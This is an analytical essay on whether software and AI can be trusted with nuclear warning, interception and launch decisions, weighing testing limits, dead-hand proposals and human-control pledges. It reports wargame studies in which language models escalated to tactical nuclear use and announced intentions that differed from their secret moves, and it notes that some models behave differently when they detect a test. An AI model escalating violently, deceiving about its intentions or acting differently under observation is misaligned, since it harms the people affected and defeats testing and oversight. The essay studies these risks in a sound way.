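The difficulty is showing that the failures are independent. Butler and Finelli give an example in which each version of a program fails once in 100,000 hours. If the versions were independent, two of them would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. Suppose they actually fail together once in 10 million hours. Testers who ran them for a century would probably never see a joint failure, and would conclude that the system was about 1,000 times safer than it was. Ruling out joint failures directly takes as much testing as the original problem did.

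Experiments give good reason to doubt that separately written programs fail independently. Butler and Finelli describe one in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of the same program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so programmers working separately can make mistakes on the same ones. A rocket on an unusual path over the Arctic might likewise cause errors in every program that reads the same radar data.

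### Starting with other evidence

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. A Bayesian calculation represents this knowledge as a prior, which describes how likely each possible failure rate seemed, and updates it with the test results. When failures are rare, the choice of prior can largely determine the answer. Conservative Bayesian methods therefore require only beliefs that engineers can defend, such as 90% confidence that a system has met its design goal. The calculation then uses whichever prior fits those beliefs and gives the least reassuring result.

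Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, applied this to driverless cars. Let *ε* be the failure rate the engineers aimed for, *θ* their prior confidence that they achieved it, and *p* the higher rate they want to rule out. In the worst case, the system only just meets the goal if it meets it at all, and otherwise has a failure rate just above *p*. After *n* trials without a failure, confidence that the rate is no higher than *p* is at least

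*θ*(1 − *ε*)^*n* / [*θ*(1 − *ε*)^*n* + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)^*n*].

The first row of the table gives their results for showing that driverless cars cause no more fatal accidents per mile than human drivers, when the design goal is to be 100 times safer. The second row gives the results of the same formula for the nuclear example, with a goal of one failure in 100 billion alarms.

| Claim to support with 95% confidence | Testing alone | With 90% prior confidence in the goal | With 10% prior confidence in the goal |
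|---|---|---|---|
| Cars as safe as human drivers | 275 million miles | 69 million miles | 476 million miles |
| No more than one failure in a billion alarms | 3 billion alarms | 0.75 billion alarms | 5.2 billion alarms |

Strong prior evidence reduces the testing needed by about three-quarters. That makes a large practical difference for cars, since Waymo's record of more than 270 million driverless miles is already about the right scale. Nuclear alarms would still need 7.5 million years of real service. It's also hard to see what would justify 90% confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest that for cars it could rest on simple safety systems, such as one that stops the car, which engineers can verify by ordinary methods. Software that judges whether an attack is real has no such simple task.

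Later work shows that even a long record without failures can mislead. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) calculated how confidence in a system changes when engineers doubt that its trials are independent. Confidence rises at first as failure-free trials accumulate, but eventually it falls, because a very long run without failures might only mean that conditions have stayed easy. Decades of peacetime warnings handled without failure could also reflect easy conditions.

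They also found that analysts need to know what type of failure occurred. In one of their worst cases, analysts who counted all failures alike could regain 95% confidence after a single failure if enough failure-free trials followed, but those who distinguished false alarms from missed detections never could, however many trials they added. A nuclear warning log that records only "error" would therefore be a poor basis for a safety claim.

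Evidence from one setting also has limited value in another. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives a numerical example in which a driverless car completes 200 clean scenarios in a new area. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from its old area raises the minimum confidence only from 84% to about 90%, where it levels off. The old evidence was more useful in this example because difficult scenarios were rarer in the new area. A warning system that goes from peace into a crisis faces more difficult scenarios, so its peacetime evidence is less useful.

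### Why realistic trials don't exist

No warning system has ever observed a real nuclear attack. Designers can use data from missile tests, space launches and past false alarms, but they have to invent the data for an attack. If they use the same simulator to train and test the software, any wrong assumption about how an enemy would attack will affect both, and the test will not reveal the error.

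People taking part in exercises usually know that nobody will die, so they may not act as they would in a real attack. Some AI models also behave differently when they detect a test. Adversaries buy new missiles and change their tactics, so the results of even a perfect test would go out of date.

Wargames fill some of this gap. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025) describes Proud Prophet, an American game in 1983 that ended in a simulated nuclear exchange. The game shocked the participants and helped turn American policy away from the idea that leaders could control nuclear escalation. A game can expose a bad assumption but does not give the probability of a war. The same is true of recent games in which language models take the place of leaders.

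### Simulated crises with language models

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had eight copies of a model run eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. They tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in three scenarios with 10 runs each. Each country could choose from 27 actions, from trade talks to a nuclear strike. Every model escalated in some form, often suddenly, and none showed a statistically significant de-escalation over time.

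Most of the models rarely chose nuclear use. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never chose it, and nuclear use made up about 0.2% of GPT-3.5's actions in the neutral scenario. A version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training chose it about 7% of the time. Rivera and colleagues called the study a proof of concept and warned that the wording of prompts probably affected the results.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and a more detailed game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in all. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing.

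A model that seems restrained in one test may not be restrained in another. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne notes that he could not fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the story, because the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios.

The game also had an accident rule, which occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one. A side reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen a large nuclear campaign and a final nuclear warning, and the accident rule raised each to all-out war. A critical post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that the study's totals count these two wars as GPT-5.2's actions. The objection is fair for the all-out wars, although GPT-5.2 did choose the lesser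 nuclear actions.

The most quoted figure, 95%, needs care because sources differ on what it measures. Payne gives it as the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, such as putting forces on alert. King's College London's announcement, *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, describes it as the share with threats of nuclear strikes, and an article in War on the Rocks as the share with tactical nuclear use. The War on the Rocks claim could also be right, since Payne's lower percentages count each model separately and either side in a game could have used the weapons.

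With so few games, the differences between models are also uncertain. Claude never started an all-out war, but it had only 14 chances, counting both sides of the game it played against itself. That record is consistent with a true rate of almost one in five. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) expected escalation in their own game, but at first their two AI-led countries avoided war. League and Dawson conclude that nobody yet knows what causes the escalation in other studies.

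The largest study tested single decisions instead of playing out a crisis. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used 151 scenarios, varying the country and wording to produce 9,514 prompts. Eight American and Chinese models answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time. They recommended either threatening or using them in 8% to 23% of responses, depending on the model.

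These rates are far below Payne's, partly because a game offers many chances to use a weapon. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns. A model with an independent 2% chance of nuclear use on each turn would use nuclear weapons in about 28% of such games, still well below Payne's 64%. The rest of the difference presumably comes from the rival's moves, the deadlines, other features of the game and the models themselves.

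Inconsistency may be the most important finding for anyone who wants advice from a model. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and on 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asks once could get a recommendation that the same model would reverse a minute later. Staff should at least repeat the question, change the order of the options and show commanders how much the answers vary. Models also chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, although Jensen and colleagues point out that some of this gap may reflect real differences in strategy.

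None of these studies measured how officers respond to such advice or tested a system that an armed force uses. A fielded system would have its own instructions, data and tools, and developers have since released newer models. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison and did not define any answer as correct, so their study can't provide an error rate. Even if it could, its 380,000 responses would be about 1/8,000 of the three billion trials needed.

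### Confidence that doesn't depend on counting trials

Engineers can check some parts of a weapons control system completely. For example, a launch interlock, a device that blocks a launch unless certain conditions hold, might have 20 yes-or-no inputs and no memory. A tester running 1,000 input combinations a second could try all 1,048,576 in under 18 minutes. Nobody could test every possible input to software that interprets radar images. The interlock, rather than the AI, should therefore enforce the rule that no missile may fire without two human keys.

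Even a complete check leaves some doubt. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a mathematical proof applies to a description of a system, which may differ from the system or the world around it. For example, an installer could connect the interlock to the wrong wire.

Physical separation limits the damage from software that nobody can check completely. In June 1980, the faulty chip could put false numbers on screens, but it could not start an engine or fire a missile. Engineers can confirm by inspection that warning software has no connection to a launch circuit, which means no software error can fire a missile directly. Like the interlock, separation does not stop the software from misleading a person.

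Safeguards that work in different ways are less likely to fail together. *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* (Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp, 2023), a paper from Britain's defence laboratory, explains why software components can be particularly prone to failing together. Two programs that read the same satellite data are therefore a weak pair, even if different companies wrote them. A satellite and a radar are a better pair, because the sunlight that caused the false alarm from Petrov's satellites would not cause one on a radar.

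Adding a simple safeguard to a complex one can also avoid part of the independence problem. Littlewood and Strigini recommend estimating the "probability of perfection", the chance that a program contains no faults at all. Suppose a complex program wrongly declares an attack in 1 of 100,000 alarms, and a second, simple program must agree. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the simple program contains any fault, the chance that both are wrong on a given alarm is at most about 1 in 100 million. This holds even if the same alarms are difficult for both programs, because a program without faults gets the difficult ones right too. But the figure of 1 in 1,000 is a judgement about the quality of the checking, and false sensor data could still cause both programs to give the wrong answer. The result is also ten times the limit.

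Slowing the response lowers the reliability that tests would have to prove. Suppose a state refuses to launch until separate instruments have confirmed nuclear explosions on its territory, and only one false alarm in ten years passes this check. Each of these alarms could then have a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of causing a mistaken launch, a thousand times the earlier figure, without raising the yearly risk. Nobody could run the three million realistic trials needed to show even this, but the state would no longer depend on near-perfect judgement 100 times a year. It might lose some of its weapons before responding, so the policy suits states with submarines or other forces that would survive an attack.

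The remaining option is to refuse to delegate the launch decision at all. Its defenders often argue that people should not give a machine a power if they cannot show that it will use that power safely.

### Who has to prove what

One objection is that nobody has shown human control to be that safe either. No state is known to have launched a nuclear weapon by mistake in the 77 years since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. Under the rule of three, this record is only enough to put the yearly chance below about 1 in 26, a bound nearly 400,000 times the proposed limit. Some of the record was also luck, since it includes Petrov's guess and the random digits of June 1980. If automated control should be rejected because it hasn't been proven safe, the same reasoning seems to apply to control by a president.

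Littlewood and Strigini make a version of this reply in their 1993 paper. They observe that surgeons make mistakes fairly often, so even a moderately dependable robot might make operations safer. If so, demanding near-perfection from the robot would lead to more deaths.

The reply is a good answer to the claim that human control has been proved safe, but it gives little support to delegation. Hospitals can count deaths under surgeons and under robots and choose the safer method. Nobody can make that comparison for nuclear launch, because testers have too few mistaken launches by people and too few realistic trials of the software to estimate either error rate. Not knowing these rates is no reason to expect fewer mistaken launches after switching to software.

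There is also less evidence for trusting machines than for trusting people. People have handled real false alarms, including several that looked convincing, whereas software with launch authority would start with no record. A state that keeps the decision with people can delegate later if better evidence appears, but a state that delegates too early might not discover its mistake until it causes a nuclear war.

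A state that fears a surprise attack may object that caution is also risky, because people might fail to respond in time and an enemy might count on that. But submarines and other forces that would survive an attack reduce this risk without requiring anyone to trust an untestable launch decision.

The argument against delegation applies to the power to start a launch, and much less to software that can only prompt officers to check a warning again. Such software still needs testing because it could cause a dangerous delay or make people careless. The argument also affects human decisions. If nobody can show that a president would judge a warning correctly in a few minutes, states should reduce how often a president has to do so.

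Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that when engineers cannot validate a requirement, the system can either go into service with limited confidence or be kept out of service. The alternative is to set a less strict requirement and treat accepting the remaining risk as a political decision. A government that wanted software to launch nuclear weapons would have to tell its legislature that it was accepting a risk nobody could measure.

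## Judging the case for delegating more

Some strategists would delegate more to machines, despite a risk that nobody can measure, because they think slow human decisions are more dangerous. An enemy might be tempted to attack if it could destroy a country's leaders before they responded, and a machine that responded faster could remove that temptation.

### An American dead hand

In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, Lowther and McGiffin (2019) made this case for the United States. They argued that stealthy cruise missiles and hypersonic weapons, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound, could leave a president at most six minutes to decide. Under their proposal, the president would choose responses in advance, and AI would detect an attack, pick one of the approved responses and direct the forces to carry it out. This system would act on its own assessment of incoming weapons, whereas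 Perimeter waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and then passed authority to officers.

They offered this as the last of four options. The others were forces that could better survive a first strike, a policy of attacking first based on strong intelligence, and missiles placed close enough to rivals to put those rivals under the same time pressure. Their main concern was not which option the United States chose. In *Strangelove redux*, Field (2019) reported that they wanted to give AI control over the launch button, which fairly describes the fourth option but not the whole article.

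O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, replied that the new weapons had not cut warning times as claimed. Russia's Avangard glide vehicle is harder to track than an ordinary intercontinental missile but slower over a long flight, so leaders would have more time. Its Poseidon nuclear torpedo can't reach a headquarters in Nebraska. The danger from cruise missiles fired from submarines near Washington is real but decades old. He also expected the software's data to be worst when it mattered most, because an enemy would plant false information before a crisis and attack sensors and communications during one. Lowther and McGiffin had cited a program that plays the board game Go, but in Go every piece is in plain view.

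Contrary to O'Brien, the Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb* argues that Russia's hypersonic and anti-satellite weapons have left people less time to verify an alert than at any point since the Cold War. But even a very short warning time doesn't show that a country should launch quickly. American submarines at sea could retaliate afterwards, so launching before the attack lands has little benefit. If that benefit is a hundredth of the harm of a mistaken launch, the earlier rule requires a warning that is more than 99% likely to be right, and automation speeds up the launch without making the warning more reliable.

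*America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2024) kept the proposal and added safeguards. A new president would work through many attack scenarios with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would process warnings faster and show the president the pre-chosen response that best fitted the attack. In automatic mode, which a president might switch on during a crisis after telling the adversary, the system would match the attack to one of these responses and authorise that response. Several differently designed algorithms would assess the same data, and a person would step in if they reached different results.

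The last safeguard fails in the most dangerous case, when every algorithm mistakes a false alarm for a real attack and nobody is called. This could happen if a realistic training scenario entered the system, as one did in 1979. Lowther and McGiffin say their design avoids giving AI decision-making authority, but in automatic mode the system decides whether there is an attack, and the president has decided only what to do if there is one.

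Their point about practice is stronger. They write that the president does not take part in the regular nuclear command exercises and so depends on military advice. A president who joined the exercises and thought through responses in peacetime would probably decide better under pressure, and both changes can be made without an automatic mode.

### Interceptors that have seconds to fire

The argument from speed is much stronger for missile defence. Suppose a ship's radar first detects a low-flying missile 45 kilometres away, approaching at one kilometre a second. If the radar needs 10 seconds to establish a track and the interceptor must launch 20 seconds before impact, a person has 15 seconds to decide, which is enough time to press "stop" but not to examine much evidence.

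Defences against intercontinental missiles often have more time to decide. The flight takes about half an hour, so crews that fire at warheads in mid-flight may have several minutes to confirm the attack. The difficult case is an interceptor designed to hit a missile while its engines are still burning, a phase that lasts roughly three to five minutes. If detection takes one minute and the interceptor's flight takes two, zero to two minutes remain for a human decision.

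American statements about human control mostly concern nuclear weapons and don't settle what interceptors may do. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, quoted by Horowitz (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the Pentagon promises to keep a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decisions on nuclear use. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* reports that officers at a 2025 conference wanted humans in the loop "or at least on" it, and ruled out letting a machine alone decide to use nuclear weapons. Applied to interceptors, the weaker standard of a human on the loop would allow a battery to fire unless someone stopped it, which would not meet Congress's 1980s requirement of an affirmative human decision for strategic interceptors.

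A mistaken nuclear launch could kill millions and bring retaliation. A mistaken interception usually does far less harm, and the harm normally ends once the interceptor hits or misses, so much weaker evidence can justify firing an interceptor. Suppose that shooting down an airliner by mistake would kill 200 people, and shooting down a nuclear warhead would save 200,000. Firing is then worthwhile if the chance that the target is a warhead exceeds 1 in 1,000.

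However, an interceptor launched from a country's own territory may look like a ballistic missile on a rival's radar, and one that destroyed a space rocket could kill astronauts or look like an attack on a satellite. Systems should therefore fire automatically only at objects heading for a defended area, in airspace that commanders have cleared, and only after checking them against announced space launches.

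Automatic fire could also mislead the president. If a false track set off the interceptors, the president might hear that the defences had engaged, and people could take this as confirmation of the attack even though it resulted from the same error. Warning staff should label the engagement as a result of the original track, and the interceptor's software should have no connection to the nuclear launch system.

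### Automation as a bargaining threat

A state might also delegate to frighten others. A threat to use nuclear weapons against a country that can strike back is hard to believe, since carrying it out could be suicidal. The strategist Thomas Schelling compared nuclear standoffs to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the car can no longer swerve, so the other driver must swerve to avoid a crash. Giving a computer the power to launch might have the same effect.

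In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested this idea with three experiments in Britain. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. Participants first read a vague public warning from Vladimir Putin against firing missiles at Russian forces or sending strike aircraft. They then read a second version in which he threatened to respond to either act by launching at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries.

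The second version came in two forms. In one, Putin would order the launch. In the other, AI would launch automatically if Russia's warning systems detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft. British and American intelligence had confirmed that this automatic system was on. Participants estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, and said whether they would support crossing it.

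The first two experiments had 800 and about 1,060 members of the public. Schwartz and Horowitz randomly assigned each person to one form of the nuclear threat, so any systematic difference between the groups' answers should come from the automation. The third experiment had only 117 Members of Parliament, who all read both forms in random order.

*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) reports that automation made the public over 13 percentage points more likely to expect nuclear use. The earlier paper gives 12.3 points for the first experiment, so the higher figure may come from the second. MPs were nine points more willing to back down when the threat was automated, but they did not find it more believable. They put the probability of nuclear use at 39.1% with automation and 38.5% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

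Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimate when a computer was in charge, because nobody can reason with a computer, and may have preferred to avoid the worst outcome. MPs may also have thought they could explain a retreat to voters more easily if the threat was unprecedented. The experiment tested neither explanation.

The nine-point effect is also less certain than it looks. In a sample of 117, it amounts to about ten people. Compared with the vague warning, the automated threat cut MPs' support for crossing the line by 13.3 points, and automation accounted for about two-thirds of this. On the original seven-point scale, however, about two-thirds of the change came from making the threat explicit, whether a person or a computer controlled the launch. In the second public experiment, Schwartz and Horowitz removed a sentence saying that a computer, not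 Putin, would make the final decision. Automation still made the threat more believable, but it no longer had a statistically significant effect on willingness to back down.

Convincing rivals would be harder for a real government than it was in the scenario. The government would be reluctant to show them its code, because they might find a weakness, and it would have a reason to bluff. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that AI will not take over decisions about nuclear use because they will always be political. Horowitz is less sure this holds for autocrats, who may distrust their officers and want fewer people between themselves and a launch. Schwartz and Horowitz say that a threat can work without being fully believed. If so, a bluff could bring some of the benefit without the danger, which weakens the case for building the real system.

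The danger would be considerable. Suppose that an automated system gives a false alarm in 1 hour out of 10,000, like the invented warning system in the earlier example, and a crisis lasts 30 days. The chance that it launches by mistake is

1 − 0.9999^720 ≈ 0.07,

or 7%. In return, the state gains a modest shift in opinion among the people it is threatening. Schwartz and Horowitz themselves conclude that states should not build such systems, because of the risks of malfunction, hacking, automation bias and escalation. They advise NATO countries to rehearse their response in case a rival builds one anyway.

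### How rivals move each other's thresholds

One state's choices can change what looks sensible to another. In the earlier example, asking a person counted as 0.3 units of harm, and the error rates were 2% for the machine and 0.5% for the person, so the threshold was 20 units of harm.

Suppose country A deploys faster missiles near country B. Delay is now more dangerous for B, so its cost of asking doubles to 0.6, and its hurried officers make mistakes in 1% of cases. Its threshold triples to 0.6 / (0.02 − 0.01), or 60. If B uses the formula for its alert measures, it may let software send mobile missiles out of their bases at the first warning. A then sees launchers moving within seconds and has less time to work out why, so A's threshold also rises in response to the other country's actions.

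In one of their options, Lowther and McGiffin would apply this pressure deliberately by placing American missiles near an adversary's borders or coasts. They hoped the shared danger would lead to arms control, as they believed it had with the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. They accepted that a single nuclear power could defeat the plan by refusing to negotiate. Until an agreement was reached, the adversary would have the same reason to automate that Lowther and McGiffin gave for the United States.

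Conventional forces can have a similar effect. Horowitz warns that a state which fears losing an AI-driven conventional war within hours may plan to launch on warning or delegate launch authority in advance. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024) describes a state showing that its drone swarms can find and destroy mobile missile launchers. A rival that relies on such launchers might respond by putting more warheads on missiles it can launch on warning.

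A mobile launcher can escape after it is found. If it drives at 40 kilometres an hour, it will be 20 kilometres away when a missile with a half-hour flight arrives. Horowitz also doubts that sensors and underwater drones will soon make submarines easy to track. But a rival that fears for its launchers may automate before anyone knows whether the tracking works.

The process can also run in reverse. If A moves its missiles or submarines farther away, B risks less by consulting people and can do so more often. In the model by Barrett and colleagues, keeping each side's missile submarines far from the other's coasts cut the median risk of inadvertent war by two-thirds.

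### Publishing the threshold or keeping it secret

Publishing a threshold can reassure a rival that no software error will start a nuclear war. It can also help an enemy, who will try to keep a grave act just below the threshold for human review. The balance between this reassurance and this risk is different for a rule about a kind of act than for a numerical limit.

A public rule that no machine may launch a nuclear weapon gives an enemy little to exploit. The enemy might hope to prevent retaliation by killing the people who can order it, so the rule needs a protected line of succession and forces that can wait for an order. A public delegation limit for an air defence battery would be much more useful to an enemy, who could learn from it how harmless an attack has to look to avoid automatic fire. States should therefore publish the nuclear rule but keep the air defence limit secret.

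Alert measures fall between the two. If a rival knows only a person can order bomber crews to start their engines, it will have less reason to fear a glitch, but it may read an accidental start as a deliberate threat. If it knows software can give the order, it may dismiss a deliberate warning as a glitch. Publishing the rule is probably still better, as long as the two sides also have a fast way to explain accidents.

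Secrecy makes least sense for an automatic launch system, because an enemy who doesn't know about the system won't be deterred by it and may set it off unknowingly. Lowther and McGiffin write that once the United States had learned of Perimeter, it signalled that it would not target Soviet leaders directly. But announcing such a system is also dangerous. Under Lowther and McGiffin's 2024 plan, anyone who wanted the United States to attack a particular country would know that feeding false data to the right sensors might be enough.

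A promise not to automate is hard for outsiders to check, for the same reason as a claim to have automated. A public promise can still have some value, because a government that breaks it risks its reputation if defectors or intercepted messages reveal the breach.

### Relieving the pressure without machines

The surest way to give leaders more time is to have forces that can survive an attack and retaliate. Lowther and McGiffin object that this means accepting many American deaths in a first strike and possibly losing the country's leaders. But automatic retaliation would not stop warheads already in flight. It could save lives only by deterring the attack or destroying weapons the enemy had not yet fired, and survivable forces also deter attacks. Lowther and McGiffin's stronger objection is that this approach would require changes, such as basing missiles on roads and railways instead of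 in silos, to a modernisation plan they already put at $494 billion over ten years.

O'Brien suggests less costly measures, including mobile command posts, aerial refuelling for the president's aircraft, and letters of last resort, which are sealed instructions for submarine commanders to follow if their government no longer exists. These letters contain decisions made in advance, like the president's choices in Lowther and McGiffin's plan, but a submarine crew has days to confirm that its country has been destroyed.

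Horowitz expects states that are confident in their ability to retaliate to take fewer risks with AI, and thinks North Korea or even Pakistan might be more tempted by automation. So a state that gets better at destroying an enemy's missiles may make itself less safe by encouraging that enemy to automate.

A state with survivable forces can also stop planning to launch on warning. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, calls on the nuclear powers to move away from plans for prompt retaliation. For a country that already has submarines at sea, this requires few new weapons and removes the decision leaders have the least time to make. It does less to calm a rival, because the rival can't easily see that the plans have changed and knows that a president could change them back. A country with most of its weapons in silos would also give up more.

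### Delegating to officers in advance

Leaders who fear being killed can delegate to people instead of machines. In the late 1950s President Eisenhower authorised senior American commanders to use nuclear weapons in certain emergencies if they could not get a decision from him in time. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, presidents up to Reagan also delegated launch authority in various circumstances. But an officer may misuse the authority, or mistake a broken communications link for the death of the president.

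Adding officers doesn't remove the always/never dilemma, because it makes retaliation after a first strike more likely but also makes a wrongful launch more likely. Suppose that each officer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of launching wrongly in a crisis and a 50% chance of surviving a first strike, and that these chances are independent. With one officer, the chance of a wrongful launch is 0.1%, and the chance that nobody survives to retaliate is 50%. With three, the figures are 0.3% and 12.5%. With ten, they are about 1% and 0.1%.

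Delegated launch authority could take effect only if separate instruments have confirmed nuclear explosions on the country's territory and neither the president nor any successor can be reached. It could also require two officers to agree. These conditions make a wrongful launch less likely, though requiring two surviving officers makes retaliation somewhat harder.

Officers seem a better choice than software for this role. They can wait, question a strange report or refuse, and ten officers are less likely to make the same mistake at once than ten copies of a program. But their judgement under attack is as untested as the software's, and they would be cut off from most sources of information. Delegating in advance is therefore worse than maintaining forces and command posts that let a president or successor decide later.

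### Whether AI could steady deterrence

Better warning also relieves the pressure, and AI may help provide it. O'Brien, who opposes a dead hand, gives an example from 1962. American intelligence had photographed the Soviet ship Aleksandrovsk loading cargo at a naval base known to store nuclear warheads, and later unloading in Cuba. Analysts did not connect the pictures until January 1963. During the crisis, American leaders were planning to bomb and invade Cuba without knowing that their files already held evidence of warheads there. Software might have matched the photographs in time to warn them.

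Horowitz gives several reasons why AI might make deterrence more stable. It could detect a launch sooner and give leaders more time to think. Armed forces want weapons that work and that they control, so they have good reasons to keep unreliable software away from nuclear launch. Software could also prevent errors that tired and poorly trained people make.

The time saved is useful only if it goes to the person deciding. In the earlier example, a president with eight minutes had three left after a three-minute briefing and two minutes to transmit the order. If software halved the briefing, the president would have four and a half minutes to decide instead of three. But staff could use the extra time to prepare more options, or planners could take faster warning as a reason to expect faster launches. *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin,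 2026) warns that AI may speed up escalation and overwhelm leaders with information. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2025) accepts that AI improves strategic warning, but adds that it also improves targeting and brings new vulnerabilities.

Other supporters would use AI mainly to study crises beforehand. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* suggests that models could explore millions of scenarios where human staff manage a handful, and that they are useful for mapping the paths a war could take, not for predicting which one it will take. The Heritage Foundation's *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* similarly argues that the Pentagon should use language models to understand how conflicts escalate. This use is sensible in peacetime, when staff can spend weeks checking a surprising result. It is riskier during a crisis, because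 the same model may recommend a nuclear option in one run and a non-nuclear one in the next.

Horowitz thinks the optimists and pessimists may both be right, at different times. In his model, people tend to trust a new technology too much at first, then too little after it disappoints them, and eventually about as much as it deserves. Officers might believe a false warning in the first period and ignore software that correctly identifies an alarm as false in the second. He describes the model as notional and has no data from nuclear forces to test it. He also suggests that a little too much distrust could be useful in detecting missile attacks, since it would protect against automation bias.

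Nuclear warning crews may never reach the third period. Experience can teach them how well software dismisses false alarms, but without real attacks it can't teach them how well the software detects one. Each major update also gives them a partly new system to judge. Their trust would have to rest mainly on tests, and a state that raises its threshold because crews have grown comfortable with the software would be relying on the wrong evidence.

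## Writing the limits into law and checking that they are kept

If a human-decision threshold exists only in an armed force's own plans, whoever is in charge can change it. Most nuclear-armed states have therefore made public promises of human control, and the United States also has a Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons and a draft law. These measures cover different acts, and software could start a nuclear alert without clearly breaking any of the promises.

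### What the nuclear powers have promised

The table compares wording collected by the Arms Control Association with the stages between a warning and a launch. The right-hand column is an interpretation, since none of the governments has published its own.

| Text | What stays under human control | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| US, British and French paper, August 2022 | "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Any task that a government does not consider critical |
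| Biden-Xi statement, November 2024 | "the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Warning, assessment, strike planning, transmission and execution |
| Section 1638 of the US defence act for 2025 | "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | Warning, assessment and strike planning |
| US report to the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference, May 2026 | "informing and executing the President's decisions" to start or end nuclear use | Single warning or planning tasks, if a person takes part somewhere |
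| Russian report to the same conference, 2026 | Human judgement plays "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" | Everything specific, since it names no function |
| Chinese white paper, November 2025 | "all relevant weapons systems" | Warning and planning software, if it does not count as a weapons system |
| Indian statement, February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons" | The work that machines do before a decision |
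| Pakistani statement to the United Nations | "nuclear weapons employment decisions" | The same functions as the Biden-Xi statement |

The 2022 paper has the widest wording, but its scope depends on what counts as "critical". Before June 1980, few officials would have thought a chip that formatted routine messages was critical to informing the president. The Biden-Xi statement is much narrower. Both countries could keep that promise while letting software detect an attack, judge it real and recommend a response, as long as a leader then approved the response.

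Section 1638 covers what happens after the president has decided. It is also a statement of policy about what AI "should not compromise", which is weaker than a ban.

The American report of May 2026 commits the United States to keeping a human in the loop "in all cases", but omits the 2022 text's phrase "all actions". One officer reading the software's summary to the president could satisfy the new wording, even though it sounds stricter than the 2022 text, which requires human control of each critical action. The Arms Control Association treats the report as reaffirming existing policy, so the change may not be deliberate.

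China's white paper also calls for people to take "ultimate responsibility". A state could meet that provision by punishing an officer after an accident the officer had no chance to prevent.

Pakistan supports "meaningful human control" and urges all nuclear-armed states to endorse it. Russia opposes using the phrase in international agreements because international law does not define it. The objection suits Russia, which prefers to regulate itself, but it is also a sound warning to drafters, since a government could sign an agreement containing an undefined phrase without changing what it does. The association lists no statement from Israel or North Korea.

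None of these texts clearly forbids software from ordering bomber crews to start their engines. Starting engines does not inform a president's decision, and it does not execute one if the president has not yet decided. India's broader wording might cover such an order. A state that wants to rule out a repeat of the June 1980 alert, this time with no duty officer involved, would have to name alert measures explicitly.

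### What Trump and Xi agreed

The most recent American-Chinese understanding is broader and vaguer. On 20 November 2026, after talks in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contains this agreement (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*, November 2026). According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (quoted in Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, December 2026).

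Without a text, even the scope of the understanding is uncertain. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes it as covering major military decisions and notes that neither side has explained how it would work. Bessent's version is not limited to major military decisions. It would prohibit the automatic modes of ship defences that the US Navy already uses if a person must approve every act, but almost nothing if switching the system on counts as involvement.

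The understanding may still be a useful starting point, because it is the first to extend the two leaders' language from nuclear use to military AI in general. Negotiators could begin with one narrow sentence that both governments publish, such as a promise that no automatic system will raise the alert level of nuclear forces.

### The Pentagon's directive

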